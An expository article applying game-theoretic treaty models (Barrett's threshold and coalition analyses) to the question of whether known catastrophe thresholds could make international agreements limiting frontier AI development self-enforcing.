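# Whether known capability thresholds make international AI agreements self-enforcing

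## What makes an international agreement enforce itself

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would commit states to limit how far or how fast they and the companies on their territory develop the most capable systems. Such an agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving or breaking it and no outsider gains by joining, given what the others do. Economists developed the idea for environmental treaties, where every country benefits from clean air but would rather have the others pay for it. Some writers on AI hope the same theory offers a way out of an arms race. If states know at what point AI development becomes catastrophic for everyone, and would lose enough from it, fear of reaching that point might keep them to an agreement that nobody polices.

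*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) records the usual objection that each member would have too great an incentive to defect and pull ahead in the race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reply in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, that this depends on the payoffs. Stopping may serve a state's own interest if it fears losing control of a superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly all economically relevant work) more than it values winning. Both sides apply the same test from game theory to different payoffs.

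### No authority above the members

No court can make a state pay for breaking a treaty the way it can make a company pay for breaking a contract. Scott Barrett, an economist who helped found this branch of treaty theory, describes the problem in *The economics of international agreements* (1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. An injured state can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can make the offender defend itself there or bear the punishment if it loses. Barrett concluded that international agreements have to be self-enforcing.

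States may also leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) explains, a party may withdraw on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Convention rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Many treaties have an exit clause. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a member withdraw if it discloses the extraordinary events behind its decision. North Korea has stayed out of that treaty even though the United Nations does not recognise its withdrawal as legitimate. Democracies leave treaties too. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) cites Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse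 gases and the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

Finke assumes that the members of an AI agreement among great powers cannot switch off each other's AI development. Their main reason to comply would then be the damage that a violation does to a state's reputation.

### Equilibria and dilemmas

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. The numbers in the table are invented. Your payoff comes first, and bold marks the equilibria.

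| | Friend goes to your favourite | Friend goes to their favourite |
|---|---|---|
| **You go to your favourite** | **3, 2** | 1, 1 |
| **You go to their favourite** | 0, 0 | **2, 3** |

If two people who want to drink together are in the same shop, whoever moves to the other shop alone will drink alone. This is true whichever shop they are in, and the payoffs don't determine which one they will choose.

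In a prisoners' dilemma, each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all prefer joint restraint. Critics of AI treaties think that the race looks like this:

| | State B restrains itself | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State A races** | 4, 1 | **2, 2** |

Each state gets one point more by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 2 points each, when they could have had 3 each by showing restraint. Talking beforehand does not help, because a promise does not change the payoffs. A court would help by penalizing defection. Barrett's FAO report uses the example of a penalty of 2 for any party that defects, which in this table makes restraint the better choice whatever the other state does.

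Now take the court away, and suppose instead that any racing at all sets off a disaster that costs each state 2.

| | State B restrains itself | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains itself** | **3, 3** | −1, 2 |
| **State A races** | 2, −1 | **0, 0** |

This is a coordination game, with more than one equilibrium, in which each party wants to restrain itself if it expects the others to. If A expects B to restrain itself, racing would bring A 2 instead of 3. If A expects B to race, the disaster will happen whatever A does, so A does better by racing too. A shared disaster is therefore a weaker means of enforcement than a court, because it deters a state only if that state expects the other to restrain itself. But states can use a treaty to build that expectation. The loss must also be large enough to outweigh the gain from racing. If the disaster took only half a point from each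 state, racing against a restrained rival would still bring 3.5 instead of 3, and the game would still be a prisoners' dilemma.

### Joining and complying

A treaty can fail because states stay out (a failure of participation) or because they join and then break its terms (a failure of compliance). *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes how the Kyoto Protocol failed in both ways. The United States never ratified it, and Canada ratified it but in 2005 had emissions 30 per cent above its target. A treaty can also achieve very little even when states join and comply. Nearly every state had joined the UN's Framework Convention on Climate Change and every party complied with it, but it did not require anyone to cut emissions. Barrett therefore asks that a treaty secure participation, compliance and deep cuts together.

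His example of success is the World Trade Organization. After it ruled against American steel tariffs, the European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and the United States lifted its tariffs before the European ones took effect. The United States never considered leaving the organization, because countries outside it can lose the low trade barriers that members get.

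Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that participation in a treaty is harder to secure than compliance with it. A state can give notice and leave, after which it no longer has to comply. The largest violation worth worrying about is a member behaving just as it would outside the treaty, so if the other members can credibly punish departure heavily enough to prevent it, they can also prevent cheating. This assumes that they notice the cheating. They can see a tariff because it is public, but they may not see the computation that produces a new AI model inside a guarded data centre.

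### The treaty game

Economists usually model a treaty as a game in three stages, which Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, lays out:

1. Each country decides independently whether to join.
2. The members choose their actions together, so as to maximise their combined payoff.
3. The outsiders choose their actions, each for itself.

A treaty is self-enforcing if, taking the others' decisions as given, no outsider wants to behave differently, the members do not want to change their obligations, no member gains by leaving, and no outsider gains by joining. Grabisch and colleagues trace the last two conditions to a 1983 analysis of price-fixing cartels.

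In the game, members always do what they have agreed. Barrett defends this assumption by citing the customary rule that treaties bind those who join them, and he regards it as minimal because states remain free to stay out. The game therefore tests only whether states participate.

### Why only three countries join

Suppose first that there is no catastrophe to fear, only a problem that gets steadily worse. There are *N* identical countries. Country *i* cuts its pollution by *q*ᵢ, all the cuts add up to *Q*, and the country's payoff is

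*bQ* − *cq*ᵢ²/2

Here *b* is what each country gains from a unit of abatement, no matter which country does it, and *c* sets how steeply a country's own costs rise as it abates more. For AI, one can read abatement as restraint.

An outsider abates until the cost of one more unit, *cq*, equals its own benefit from that unit, *b*, so it abates *q* = *b*/*c*. The *k* members of a treaty count the benefit to all of them, so each continues until *cq* = *kb* and abates *kb*/*c*. Total abatement is therefore *Q* = (*k*² + *N* − *k*)*b*/*c*. In units of *b*²/*c*, a member's payoff is *N* + *k*²/2 − *k* and an outsider's is *N* + *k*² − *k* − ½.

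| Members | Each member abates | A member gets | The same country gets if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2*b*/*c* | *N* | *N* − 0.5 |
| 3 | 3*b*/*c* | *N* + 1.5 | *N* + 1.5 |
| 4 | 4*b*/*c* | *N* + 4 | *N* + 5.5 |
| 5 | 5*b*/*c* | *N* + 7.5 | *N* + 11.5 |

A treaty of four is unstable because each member gains by leaving. When one leaves, it cuts its abatement from 4*b*/*c* to *b*/*c*, and the other three each cut theirs to 3*b*/*c*. Total abatement drops by 6*b*/*c*, so the leaver loses 6 units of benefit, but it saves 7.5 in abatement costs, for a net gain of 1.5. The gain from leaving a treaty of *k* members is (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3)/2, which is zero at three members and grows quickly after that. The third member is indifferent between joining and staying out, so a treaty of three is stable only under the convention that an indifferent country joins.

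This pessimistic finding goes back to Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In his FAO report, Barrett calculates the payoffs for ten countries. Their combined payoff is 38,000 without a treaty, 57,200 with the stable treaty among three of them, and 200,000 with full cooperation, so the treaty captures about 12 per cent of the possible gain. With a hundred countries, the same formulas give roughly 0.1 per cent.

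The number three is not very reliable, because it depends on the payoff functions assumed. With other functions, the FAO report finds stable treaties ranging from no members to full membership, though large ones appear only where full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation. Grabisch and colleagues list additions that economists have made to enlarge the treaty, including side payments, punishments, links to other issues and a minimum number of ratifications.

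The result also depends on what the remaining members do after a country leaves. In a treaty of all ten countries, each gets 50 units. A country that leaves gets 81.5 if the other nine carry on together, but only 9.5 if the whole treaty collapses. One school of theorists assumes the treaty would collapse, and so finds that every country stays. But it is hard to see why the other nine would punish one country by cutting their own payoffs from 41.5 units each to 9.5.

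Repetition is another possible remedy, since states that deal with each other for decades can answer defection with defection. Barrett accepts that sufficiently patient players could then sustain any feasible outcome, but only if they never renegotiate. Real parties do renegotiate, and full cooperation may then fail with three or more players.

An AI race may have only two players that matter, and the baseline result is much better for two players because both join the treaty. Each gets 2 units as a member and would get 1.5 by leaving openly, because its partner would then stop making the extra effort. With so few parties, hidden cheating is a greater danger than open exit, since a member that stayed in but secretly abated only *b*/*c* would get 2.5.

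### The claim and its conditions

The claim examined here is that a catastrophe can provide the punishment missing from the baseline. Barrett (2013) showed that a known climate threshold can sustain a treaty that every country joins, if crossing it would cause a large enough loss. Four things must be true for the claim to apply to AI.

- There is a catastrophe threshold, a point beyond which a catastrophe shared by all occurs or becomes much more likely. If the danger merely grew a little with each advance, the baseline would apply.
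- States know where that point lies.
- The loss from crossing it is large relative to the cost of restraint, which includes whatever a state gives up by not getting there first.
- States can observe a crossing, and preferably the approach to one.

The last condition is unnecessary in Barrett's model because its members keep their word, but states in an AI agreement might not. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI firms that share a risk of disaster, and find that restraint is harder to sustain when each can hide its newest capabilities for a while. The preamble of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that the treaty's stability depends on being able to verify every party's compliance.

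### What "threshold" can mean

The catastrophe threshold is a fact about the world, so negotiators cannot choose where it lies. It may also move. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold rises as safety research advances.

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, set by a developer or regulator, that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. AI companies publish these thresholds in their safety frameworks. A model can pass a threshold without any disaster, and the company may add the safeguards and continue.

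A negotiated limit is a line that the parties agree not to cross, wherever the catastrophe threshold lies, such as the 2°C limit on global warming. Proposals for AI often use a compute threshold, a cap on the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) collects several of these proposals. One would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban any above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while another would have an international body take over at 10²⁴ FLOP. Finke notes that a compute cap would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models trained under it. A limit that is safe when states sign it can therefore become unsafe even if they all comply.

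(A warning for readers of the literature: Roussel and colleagues write of a "catastrophic threshold" too, but they mean the cost of disaster at which a state stops wanting to race, not a level of AI ability.)

Distinguishing a treaty's limit from the catastrophe threshold matters because only crossing the threshold triggers the punishment, which is the catastrophe itself. A draft treaty quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) bans superintelligence and any activity that materially advances towards it, on the ground that nobody knows when further progress would produce it. This is a sensible precaution, but if the limit is well short of the danger, a state can exceed it slightly without causing a disaster. Unless the breach sets off a race that ends in one, that state is back in the prisoners' dilemma, and the other members need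 another way to make it comply.

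## Treaties when the catastrophe threshold is known

Barrett's 2013 model takes the treaty game that ended with three members and changes one thing. Benefits and costs are as before, but if total abatement falls short of a threshold, *Q̄*, every country also loses a fixed amount *X*:

- if *Q* ≥ *Q̄*, country *i* gets *bQ* − *cq*ᵢ²/2
- if *Q* < *Q̄*, country *i* gets *bQ* − *cq*ᵢ²/2 − *X*

For the climate, *b* measures the relief from gradual warming and *X* the damage from an abrupt change, such as the loss of an ice sheet. Every country knows *Q̄* exactly. Barrett also assumes that *Q̄* is greater than *bN*²/*c*, the amount *N* fully cooperating countries would abate if gradual warming were their only concern. Otherwise, a good treaty on gradual warming would also avert the catastrophe.

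### Worth avoiding, and self-enforcing

In Barrett's main example there are 20 countries, *b* and *c* are both 1, and the threshold is 600, so each country must abate 30 if they share the work equally. His formulas give these payoffs:

| What the countries do | What a country gets |
|---|---|
| All abate 30 and just reach the threshold | 150 |
| All cooperate on gradual harm only, abating 20 each | 200 − *X* |
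| One drops to 1 while the others stay at 30 | 570.5 − *X* (for the one that drops) |
| Nobody cooperates, and all abate 1 | 19.5 − *X* |

The countries as a group should avoid the catastrophe if 150 is at least 200 − *X*, that is, if *X* is at least 50. But if a single country expects the others to abate 30, dropping to 1 saves it 449.5 in costs and loses it 29 in benefits, a net gain of 420.5, while also bringing on the catastrophe. It will therefore keep to 30 only if *X* is at least 420.5.

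In general, avoiding the catastrophe is collectively worthwhile (Barrett's inequality 3) if

*X* ≥ *b*²*N*²/2*c* − (*bQ̄* − *cQ̄*²/2*N*²)

and it is a Nash equilibrium (his inequality 4) if

*X* ≥ *b*²/2*c* − (*bQ̄*/*N* − *cQ̄*²/2*N*²)

The two conditions are easier to compare with their right-hand sides written as squares. The first is (*c*/2)(*Q̄*/*N* − *bN*/*c*)², and the second is (*c*/2)(*Q̄*/*N* − *b*/*c*)². In both, *Q̄*/*N* is a country's share of the effort, and the subtracted term is the effort it would have made anyway, which is *bN*/*c* in a group that cooperates but has given up on the threshold, and *b*/*c* for a country acting alone. The loss must be large enough to justify the extra effort, which is greater for a country deciding alone.

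Barrett sets out three cases in his Proposition 1. When *X* is below 50, avoiding the catastrophe costs more than it is worth, and the countries still face the prisoners' dilemma over gradual harm. When *X* is 420.5 or more, they are in a coordination game. In between, they face a prisoners' dilemma over the catastrophe itself, because they would all be better off avoiding it but each gains by defecting.

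Even when *X* exceeds 420.5, the countries can fail to avert the catastrophe. If each country expects the others to abate 1 each, it would have to abate 581 to avert the catastrophe by itself, which would be worthwhile only if *X* exceeded 168,200. The countries need a way to settle on the better equilibrium, and a treaty provides one.

### What happens when a member leaves

Barrett first shows how such a treaty enforces itself by using a game that Milinski and colleagues had designed for an experiment. Six players have €40 each. Unless they contribute €120 between them, each has a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever it has left. A treaty asks every player for €20. If one player leaves the treaty and contributes nothing, and the total falls short, that player can expect to keep only €4, so it would pay up to €36 to close a gap. The other five know this, so they contribute only €84, or €16.80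 each, which leaves a gap of exactly €36. The leaver fills the gap and ends up with €4, when it would have kept €20 as a member.

The climate model works the same way:

1. A country leaves the treaty. It will fill a gap of up to *b*/*c* + √(2*X*/*c*). If the gap is any larger, it prefers to abate *b*/*c* and suffer the catastrophe.
2. The remaining members reduce their combined abatement to *Q̄* − *b*/*c* − √(2*X*/*c*), so that the gap is the largest one that the leaver will fill.
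3. The leaver fills it, and the countries avert the catastrophe.

Inside the treaty the leaver was abating *Q̄*/*N*. Leaving therefore gains it nothing if

*b*/*c* + √(2*X*/*c*) ≥ *Q̄*/*N*

If *X* is 800, for example, a country that leaves has to abate 41 instead of 30, and its payoff falls from 150 to −240.5. The other nineteen abate about 29.4 each and gain roughly 17 apiece. Their threat is believable because they gain from carrying it out, unlike the threat in the baseline game to abandon the whole treaty.

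The condition rearranges to inequality 4, so a treaty can sustain full cooperation whenever avoiding the catastrophe is already a Nash equilibrium (Proposition 2).

All twenty countries therefore join the treaty (Proposition 3). A country that would abate more outside the treaty than inside it wants to join. Spreading the work over all twenty is also the cheapest way to reach 600 units of abatement, because each extra unit costs a country more than the last. Barrett proves that if nineteen countries could avoid the catastrophe by coordinating, so could twenty. Before the negotiations, no country knows whether it would be a member or an outsider, so all prefer the universal treaty.

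### No room for a safety margin

The treaty keeps total abatement exactly at the threshold. Suppose cautious negotiators asked each country for 31 instead of 30, raising the total from 600 to 620. A member could then drop to 11 without causing a catastrophe, and would gain 400. The threat of catastrophe deters members only from letting the total fall below the threshold, so they will be tempted to use up any margin the treaty adds.

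The economist Thomas Schelling sent Barrett an anecdote about this from the nuclear age. People had speculated that the atmosphere could tolerate only so many nuclear explosions before one more would set the globe alight. The thought was that if anyone could establish that limit, it would be a great idea to set off enough bombs to get close to it, because nobody would then dare to use another.

A self-enforcing AI agreement of this kind would likewise allow development up to the catastrophe threshold, though most people who worry about AI would want to stop well before that.

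### When the loss is not large enough

When *X* is between 50 and 420.5, the threat to leave a gap no longer deters countries from leaving. At *X* = 300, a country that left would fill a gap of only about 25.5, less than the 30 it abates as a member. It therefore leaves, abates less, and gets 275 instead of 150.

The remaining nineteen might threaten to give up on avoiding the threshold if a country leaves. This threat would keep every country in if *X* were at least 211.5 and the others were sure to carry it out. But by Barrett's formulas, once *X* exceeds about 60, they would rather make up for a country's departure than suffer the catastrophe. Below that level they would carry out the threat, but *X* is too small for it to deter a country from leaving. Barrett finds that cooperation to avoid the catastrophe fails completely in this example. The countries can still sign the treaty of three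 from the baseline game, in which each member abates 3 and each of the others abates 1. Their total abatement is then 26, and they need 600 to avoid the catastrophe.

Raising the threshold to 4,000 helps a little, because covering for a country that leaves becomes so expensive that the others might actually give up. Avoiding the catastrophe is then worthwhile from *X* = 16,200 and self-enforcing by coordination from 19,800.5. Between those values, cooperation succeeds only for losses from 16,361.5 to 16,371.5. Even there, each country gains little, ending up with −16,000 instead of about −16,350, because averting the catastrophe costs nearly as much as suffering it. This illustrates Barrett's Proposition 4, which says that cooperation may avert a catastrophe in special circumstances but improves welfare relatively little.

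This region exists only because abatement does some good besides preventing the catastrophe. If *b* were zero, the two conditions would coincide, at *X* = 450 in the main example. Barrett found this surprising, since one would expect extra benefits to help. He attributes it to defectors still enjoying the benefits of everyone else's abatement, which makes defection more tempting. His formula supports a narrower claim. Raising *b* from 0 to 1 slightly reduces the loss needed to deter a defector, from 450 to 420.5, because the defector now gives up some benefits too. But it reduces the loss at which avoidance becomes worthwhile much more, from 450 to 50. Side benefits thus give countries good reason to want a treaty in many cases where fear of the catastrophe is too weak to deter defection. The same would apply to AI if restraint also brought side benefits, such as less misuse, as it might.

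### Treaties that only some countries join

Barrett concluded that if twenty countries cannot coordinate to avoid the catastrophe, no smaller number can. Wagener and de Zeeuw are more optimistic in *Stable Partial Cooperation in Managing Systems with Tipping Points* (2021). In their model, a coalition and the outsiders choose at the same time. The coalition's members act as a single bloc, but the coalition can no longer move first to force the choice of a country that leaves.

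Wagener and de Zeeuw work through an example in which ten parties pollute a shared ecosystem. Preventing it from tipping is worthwhile if the parties give environmental damage a weight of at least 0.094, and is a Nash equilibrium without any coalition if the weight is at least 0.377. Stable coalitions of two to seven members prevent tipping at weights down to 0.233, which covers about half of the range between those two values. Below 0.233, only coalitions of eight or more could prevent it, and those are unstable. Wagener and de Zeeuw add that the parties lose little from tipping at such low weights.

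They report a similar result for Barrett's own model, and his main example shows why. When *X* is 288, an outsider will abate up to 25. If eleven countries form a bloc, the nine outsiders can supply 225 of the 600 needed to avoid the catastrophe, and the members can supply the other 375, about 34 each. Every member stays because if one left, the ten remaining members and ten outsiders would be willing to abate at most 590 in total, which is too little to prevent the catastrophe.

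However, each outsider gets 287.5, while each member gets only about 19. A member acting in its own interest would never abate more than 25, so it would gain a lot by secretly abating less than its share of 34. Partial treaties can therefore help with smaller losses, but only if their members comply.

### How much depends on members keeping their word

As in the baseline game, Barrett assumes that members do what they have agreed. Here the assumption also ensures that the countries end up in the better equilibrium when there are two.

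If the loss is above 420.5, compliance hardly depends on the assumption, because a member that cheated would bring the catastrophe on itself. Below that value, the assumption is essential for compliance, even with very few countries. Barrett finds that with three or fewer countries, a treaty can avert the catastrophe wherever doing so is worthwhile, even if coordination alone would fail. This seems encouraging for AI, where two powers might be enough to make an agreement.

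But suppose two countries must abate 10 between them, with *b* and *c* still equal to 1. Avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile if *X* is at least 4.5, and is a Nash equilibrium if *X* is at least 8. If *X* is 7, each country gets −2.5 under the treaty. If one leaves openly, the treaty no longer binds the other, so both abate only 1 and each gets −5.5. If one stays in but secretly abates only 1, it gets −1.5. Fear of the catastrophe would therefore keep both countries in the treaty but would not stop either from cheating.

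### Countries that differ

In Barrett's model, all countries have the same costs and suffer the same loss. Emmerling, Kornek and colleagues (2020), in *Climate thresholds and heterogeneous regions*, drop that assumption and the assumption that the coalition moves first. If a region leaves the coalition, the others either make up for its contribution or let the world cross the threshold. The paper calls a region pivotal if its departure would lead the others to let the world cross the threshold.

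They tested this in two computer models of the global economy and climate, usually with a catastrophe that costs 4 per cent of GDP each period. In the simpler model, MICA, eight of the eleven regions were pivotal when the threshold was 2.5°C of warming. Six of those, including the United States, Europe and India, preferred to stay in an agreement that included every region, but would have left without the threshold. China and the Middle East still wanted to leave, because their share of the emissions cuts would cost them more than the catastrophe. With the threshold at 3°C, no region wanted to stay. If the remaining regions would cut emissions further to make up for one that leaves, the threshold makes leaving more attractive than it would be without one.

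Emmerling and colleagues tried 45 combinations of threshold and damage. In 9 of them, all in a narrow band, payments from winners to losers could stabilise the full agreement. In the second model, WITCH, which accounts for how slowly energy systems change, the threshold did much less to keep regions in the agreement. The same mechanism operates in both models, but its strength differs, so they are poor evidence of how many states a real threshold would keep in an agreement. The results also depend on how a region expects the others to react if it leaves. A region has more reason to stay if it thinks its exit would start a chain of departures.

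The same distinction matters for AI, but restraint by different states may not add up as abatement does. If a single state's system can cross the catastrophe threshold, extra restraint elsewhere cannot make up for it. Avoiding catastrophe then depends on every state able to build such a system, which strengthens the deterrent. But the other states can no longer threaten a defector with leaving a gap for it to fill, so only each state's own fear of what will happen if it builds the system restrains it.

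Iris and Tavoni (2016) model countries that differ in how much they worry about a threshold, and find that stable coalitions consist mostly of the more worried ones. A coalition may shrink if enough countries do not worry at all, however worried the rest are. An AI agreement would face the same problem if a capable state did not believe in the catastrophe.

A treaty can still hold despite differences between countries if members have other ways to discourage leaving. Jain and Rao (2022), in *International cooperation and competition in orbit-use management*, apply Barrett's approach to space debris, which beyond a certain density would keep multiplying through collisions and could make orbits unusable. The countries in their model differ in launch costs and market size, but would lose equally from the catastrophe. Each can regulate foreign satellites as a condition of selling services to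 its customers. If enough debris is already in orbit, there can be an equilibrium in which all countries regulate all satellites, which supports the treaty by making leaving less attractive.

### One decision or many

Barrett says his model can be read as compressing perhaps a century of decisions into a single choice. In reality, countries can delay, watch one another and renegotiate. Schmidt (2017), in *Dynamic cooperation with tipping points in the climate system*, finds that this can help cooperation. Countries that do not cooperate tend to put off their effort until the last minute, when doing so much at once is very expensive. Cooperation lets them spread the work out, which gives them another reason to join. *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (Kováč and Schmidt, 2019) allows several rounds of negotiation. In this model, a single holdout delays the long-term contract for everybody,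 and the wish to avoid that delay can keep a large coalition together.

Treaties can also weaken over time. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) models regions that differ from one another and whose emissions warm the climate. As the temperature rises, the gap between what outsiders and members may emit widens, which can make participation harder to sustain even when cooperation would leave countries better off overall. If AI follows the same pattern, states would be most tempted to leave a treaty as they neared the danger.

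If a treaty fails to prevent a catastrophe, a later one may also be unable to reverse it. In Wagener and de Zeeuw's pollution example, restoring an ecosystem that has already tipped becomes worthwhile at a weight of 0.83, compared with 0.094 for preventing the damage, and becomes a Nash equilibrium only at 2.13. Some damage is therefore physically reversible but permanent in practice, because the coalition needed to undo it would not hold.

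### No prize for crossing

In Barrett's model, a defector gains only the saved cost of abatement and suffers the same catastrophe as every other country. A state that pushes ahead with AI may also hope for a first-mover advantage. If that advantage would outlast the catastrophe, the loss needed to deter the state rises by the advantage's full value. In the main example, an advantage worth 100 would raise the required loss per country from 420.5 to 520.5. The required loss would be larger still if the state thought that winning would also spare it part of the damage.

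## Treaties when the threshold is uncertain

The countries in Barrett's example know that they must abate exactly 600. Nobody knows the equivalent threshold for the climate, let alone for AI. States may also be unsure how much damage a catastrophe would do. Barrett finds that uncertainty about the damage hardly matters, while uncertainty about where the threshold lies can make the treaty fail.

### Not knowing how bad it would be

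Suppose the countries know that the threshold is 600 but not how much they would lose by missing it. A risk-neutral country, which cares only about the average outcome, treats an even chance of losing 841 the same as a certain loss of 420.5. The earlier conditions therefore hold with the expected loss in place of *X*, and a large enough expected loss still deters defection.

Barrett's real-life example is the Millennium Bug, which people feared would make computers fail when the year 2000 began. Everyone knew the date, but not what the failures would cost. Little happened, and Barrett says we will never know whether the repairs worked or the fears were exaggerated.

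This works only if the average exists, and some distributions with very likely extremes have no average. Countries must also agree on the average. If one country expects to lose 300 and the others expect to lose 600, the first country's estimate is below 420.5, so it will defect even if the others' fears are justified.

Emmerling and colleagues modeled regions' decisions when there was an even chance that crossing the threshold would do no damage. In the MICA model, six regions that would otherwise have left the full agreement stayed when damage from crossing 2.5°C was certain. Two of them, Africa and Latin America, left when it was uncertain. In the WITCH model, no region changed its decision. These results do not necessarily contradict Barrett's claim, which is about uncertainty that leaves the expected damage unchanged, because the even chance of no damage halved the expected damage. The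 regions also learned whether crossing the threshold would do damage before they chose their emissions, so they could expect to free-ride if it would not.

Emmerling and colleagues point out that their coin toss can equally be read as uncertainty about where the threshold lies, either at 2.5°C or infinitely far away. Doubt about whether superintelligence is feasible can also be read as uncertainty about where its threshold lies.

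### Not knowing where it lies

Uncertainty about the threshold reduces the expected punishment for a small lapse. When countries know the threshold, each of them loses all of *X* if they fall one unit short. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 450 and 750, falling one unit short of 750 adds only a 1-in-300 chance of losing *X*.

Barrett writes *F*(*Q*) for the probability that a total abatement of *Q* is enough, and *f*(*Q*) for the rate at which that probability rises with each extra unit. Countries choosing together abate until

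*bN* − *cq* + *XNf*(*Q*) = 0

and a country choosing separately abates until

*b* − *cq* + *Xf*(*Q*) = 0

The first term is the ordinary benefit of one more unit, the second is its cost, and the third is the expected loss that it prevents. The group counts the benefit and the prevented loss for all *N* countries, while a single country counts only its own. (These are conditions for a local optimum. One still has to check that giving up on the threshold would not be better.)

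In the 20-country example, with *b* and *c* equal to 1 and *X* equal to 1,000, each country abates 30 if they all know that the threshold is 600, and none wants to defect. If they know only that it lies between 450 and 750, the group does best when each country abates 37.5, which rules out catastrophe. But a country that expects the others to abate 37.5 each prefers to abate about 4.3. Defecting saves it about 660, after subtracting the lost benefits of abatement, and creates an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of only 111. All the countries reason this way, so total abatement falls far below 450. At that level, no country can reduce the risk by abating a little more, so each ends up abating 1.

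In Barrett's model, uncertainty about the damage from crossing the threshold leaves the best joint effort unchanged, whereas uncertainty about the threshold's location may raise it a lot (Proposition 5). Uncertainty about the location is also very likely to turn a coordination game into a prisoners' dilemma (Proposition 6). It therefore makes the countries want to abate more but causes them to abate less (Proposition 7). The experiments in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) support the contrast between the two kinds of uncertainty.

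A uniform distribution like this one is unusually favorable to a treaty because it has a top end at which the risk is zero. With a bell curve, the risk fades gradually and no amount of abatement eliminates it. Countries may still coordinate on a much safer outcome, though not the best one, if the loss is very large, the curve is narrow and there are few countries. Barrett thinks the climate meets these conditions poorly. AI may at least involve few countries. Whether the curve has thin or fat tails makes little difference in his model.

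Extreme risk aversion among states would make a great difference. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that if the probability of ever larger catastrophes does not shrink faster than the losses grow, the expected gain from cutting emissions is infinite. Barrett replies that every country would then cut emissions as hard as it could, whatever the others did, and nobody would need a treaty. Weitzman's result holds only if there is no limit to how bad an outcome can seem. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whom Barrett cites, objected that individuals would then put an infinite value on a small reduction in the risk of death, which they plainly do not.

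### How much uncertainty a treaty can tolerate

Barrett calculates how large the loss from a catastrophe must be for the 20 countries to rule it out when the threshold averages 600 but its range varies. If the countries act in the group's interest, the required loss is 50 with a known threshold, 55 with a range of 590 to 610, and 153 with a range of 450 to 750. If they coordinate out of self-interest, the corresponding losses are 421, 8,703 and 13,323. On these figures, even slight uncertainty makes self-interested coordination far harder, a finding Barrett calls disturbing.

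The jump is inconsistent with his own payoffs. Suppose every country abates *Q*max/*N*, so total abatement is at the top of the range and the risk is zero. If one country then considers doing less while the others keep to their shares, it faces two temptations.

- **Shaving a little off its share.** The first unit saves *cQ*max/*N* in cost and forfeits *b* in benefit. It also adds a chance of 1/(*Q*max − *Q*min) of losing *X*. Shaving does not pay if *X* ≥ (*Q*max − *Q*min)(*cQ*max/*N* − *b*).
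- **Giving up.** The country abates only *b*/*c* and accepts the catastrophe. This does not pay if *X* ≥ (*c*/2)(*Q*max/*N* − *b*/*c*)², the condition for a known threshold at *Q*max.

Intermediate cuts need no separate condition because each further unit saves less than the one before while adding the same risk. If cutting the first unit isn't worthwhile, cutting the next ones isn't either. The loss must therefore be at least the larger of the two amounts. With a range of 590 to 610, these are 20 × 29.5 = 590 and 29.5²/2 ≈ 435, so the loss must be at least 590 for the treaty to hold.

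Applying the same method to the whole group confirms Barrett's joint figures for the two narrower ranges but gives higher figures for the two wider ones. For the wider ranges, at his figures, the group would do better to reduce the risk than to eliminate it.

| Threshold | Joint avoidance, Barrett | Joint avoidance, derived here | Coordination, Barrett | Coordination, derived here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
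| 600 exactly | 50 | 50 | 421 | 420.5 |
| 590–610 | 55 | 55 | 8,703 | 590 |
| 550–650 | 78 | 78 | 9,923 | 3,150 |
| 500–700 | 113 | 150 | 11,560 | 6,800 |
| 450–750 | 153 | 262.5 | 13,323 | 10,950 |

Barrett's published row of coordination figures for the uncertain cases appears to be a mistake. Each figure is 20 times the loss that a known threshold at the top of the range would require, and 20 is the number of countries. If this rule were right, shrinking the range to nothing would leave a required loss of 8,410, but his own result for a known threshold is 420.5. He also gives a formula for how much a country wants to abate inside the range, *b*/*c* + *X*/*c*(*Q*max − *Q*min). At a loss of 590, with a range of 590 to 610, this gives 30.5, exactly the share needed to rule out the catastrophe.

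A later model supports the derived version. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) describes a game in which ten players can each contribute ten cheap units and ten expensive ones. An expensive unit costs €1 and returns 5 cents to each player, including the contributor, and missing the threshold costs each player €15. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, withholding one unit saves a player 95 cents but adds a 10 per cent chance of losing €15, an expected loss of €1.50. If it lies between 140 and 160, the added chance is only 5 per cent and the expected loss is 75 cents, which is less than the saving. Withholding is therefore worthwhile when the range is wider than 15 ÷ 0.95, or 15.8 units, which is the shaving condition with a constant unit cost.

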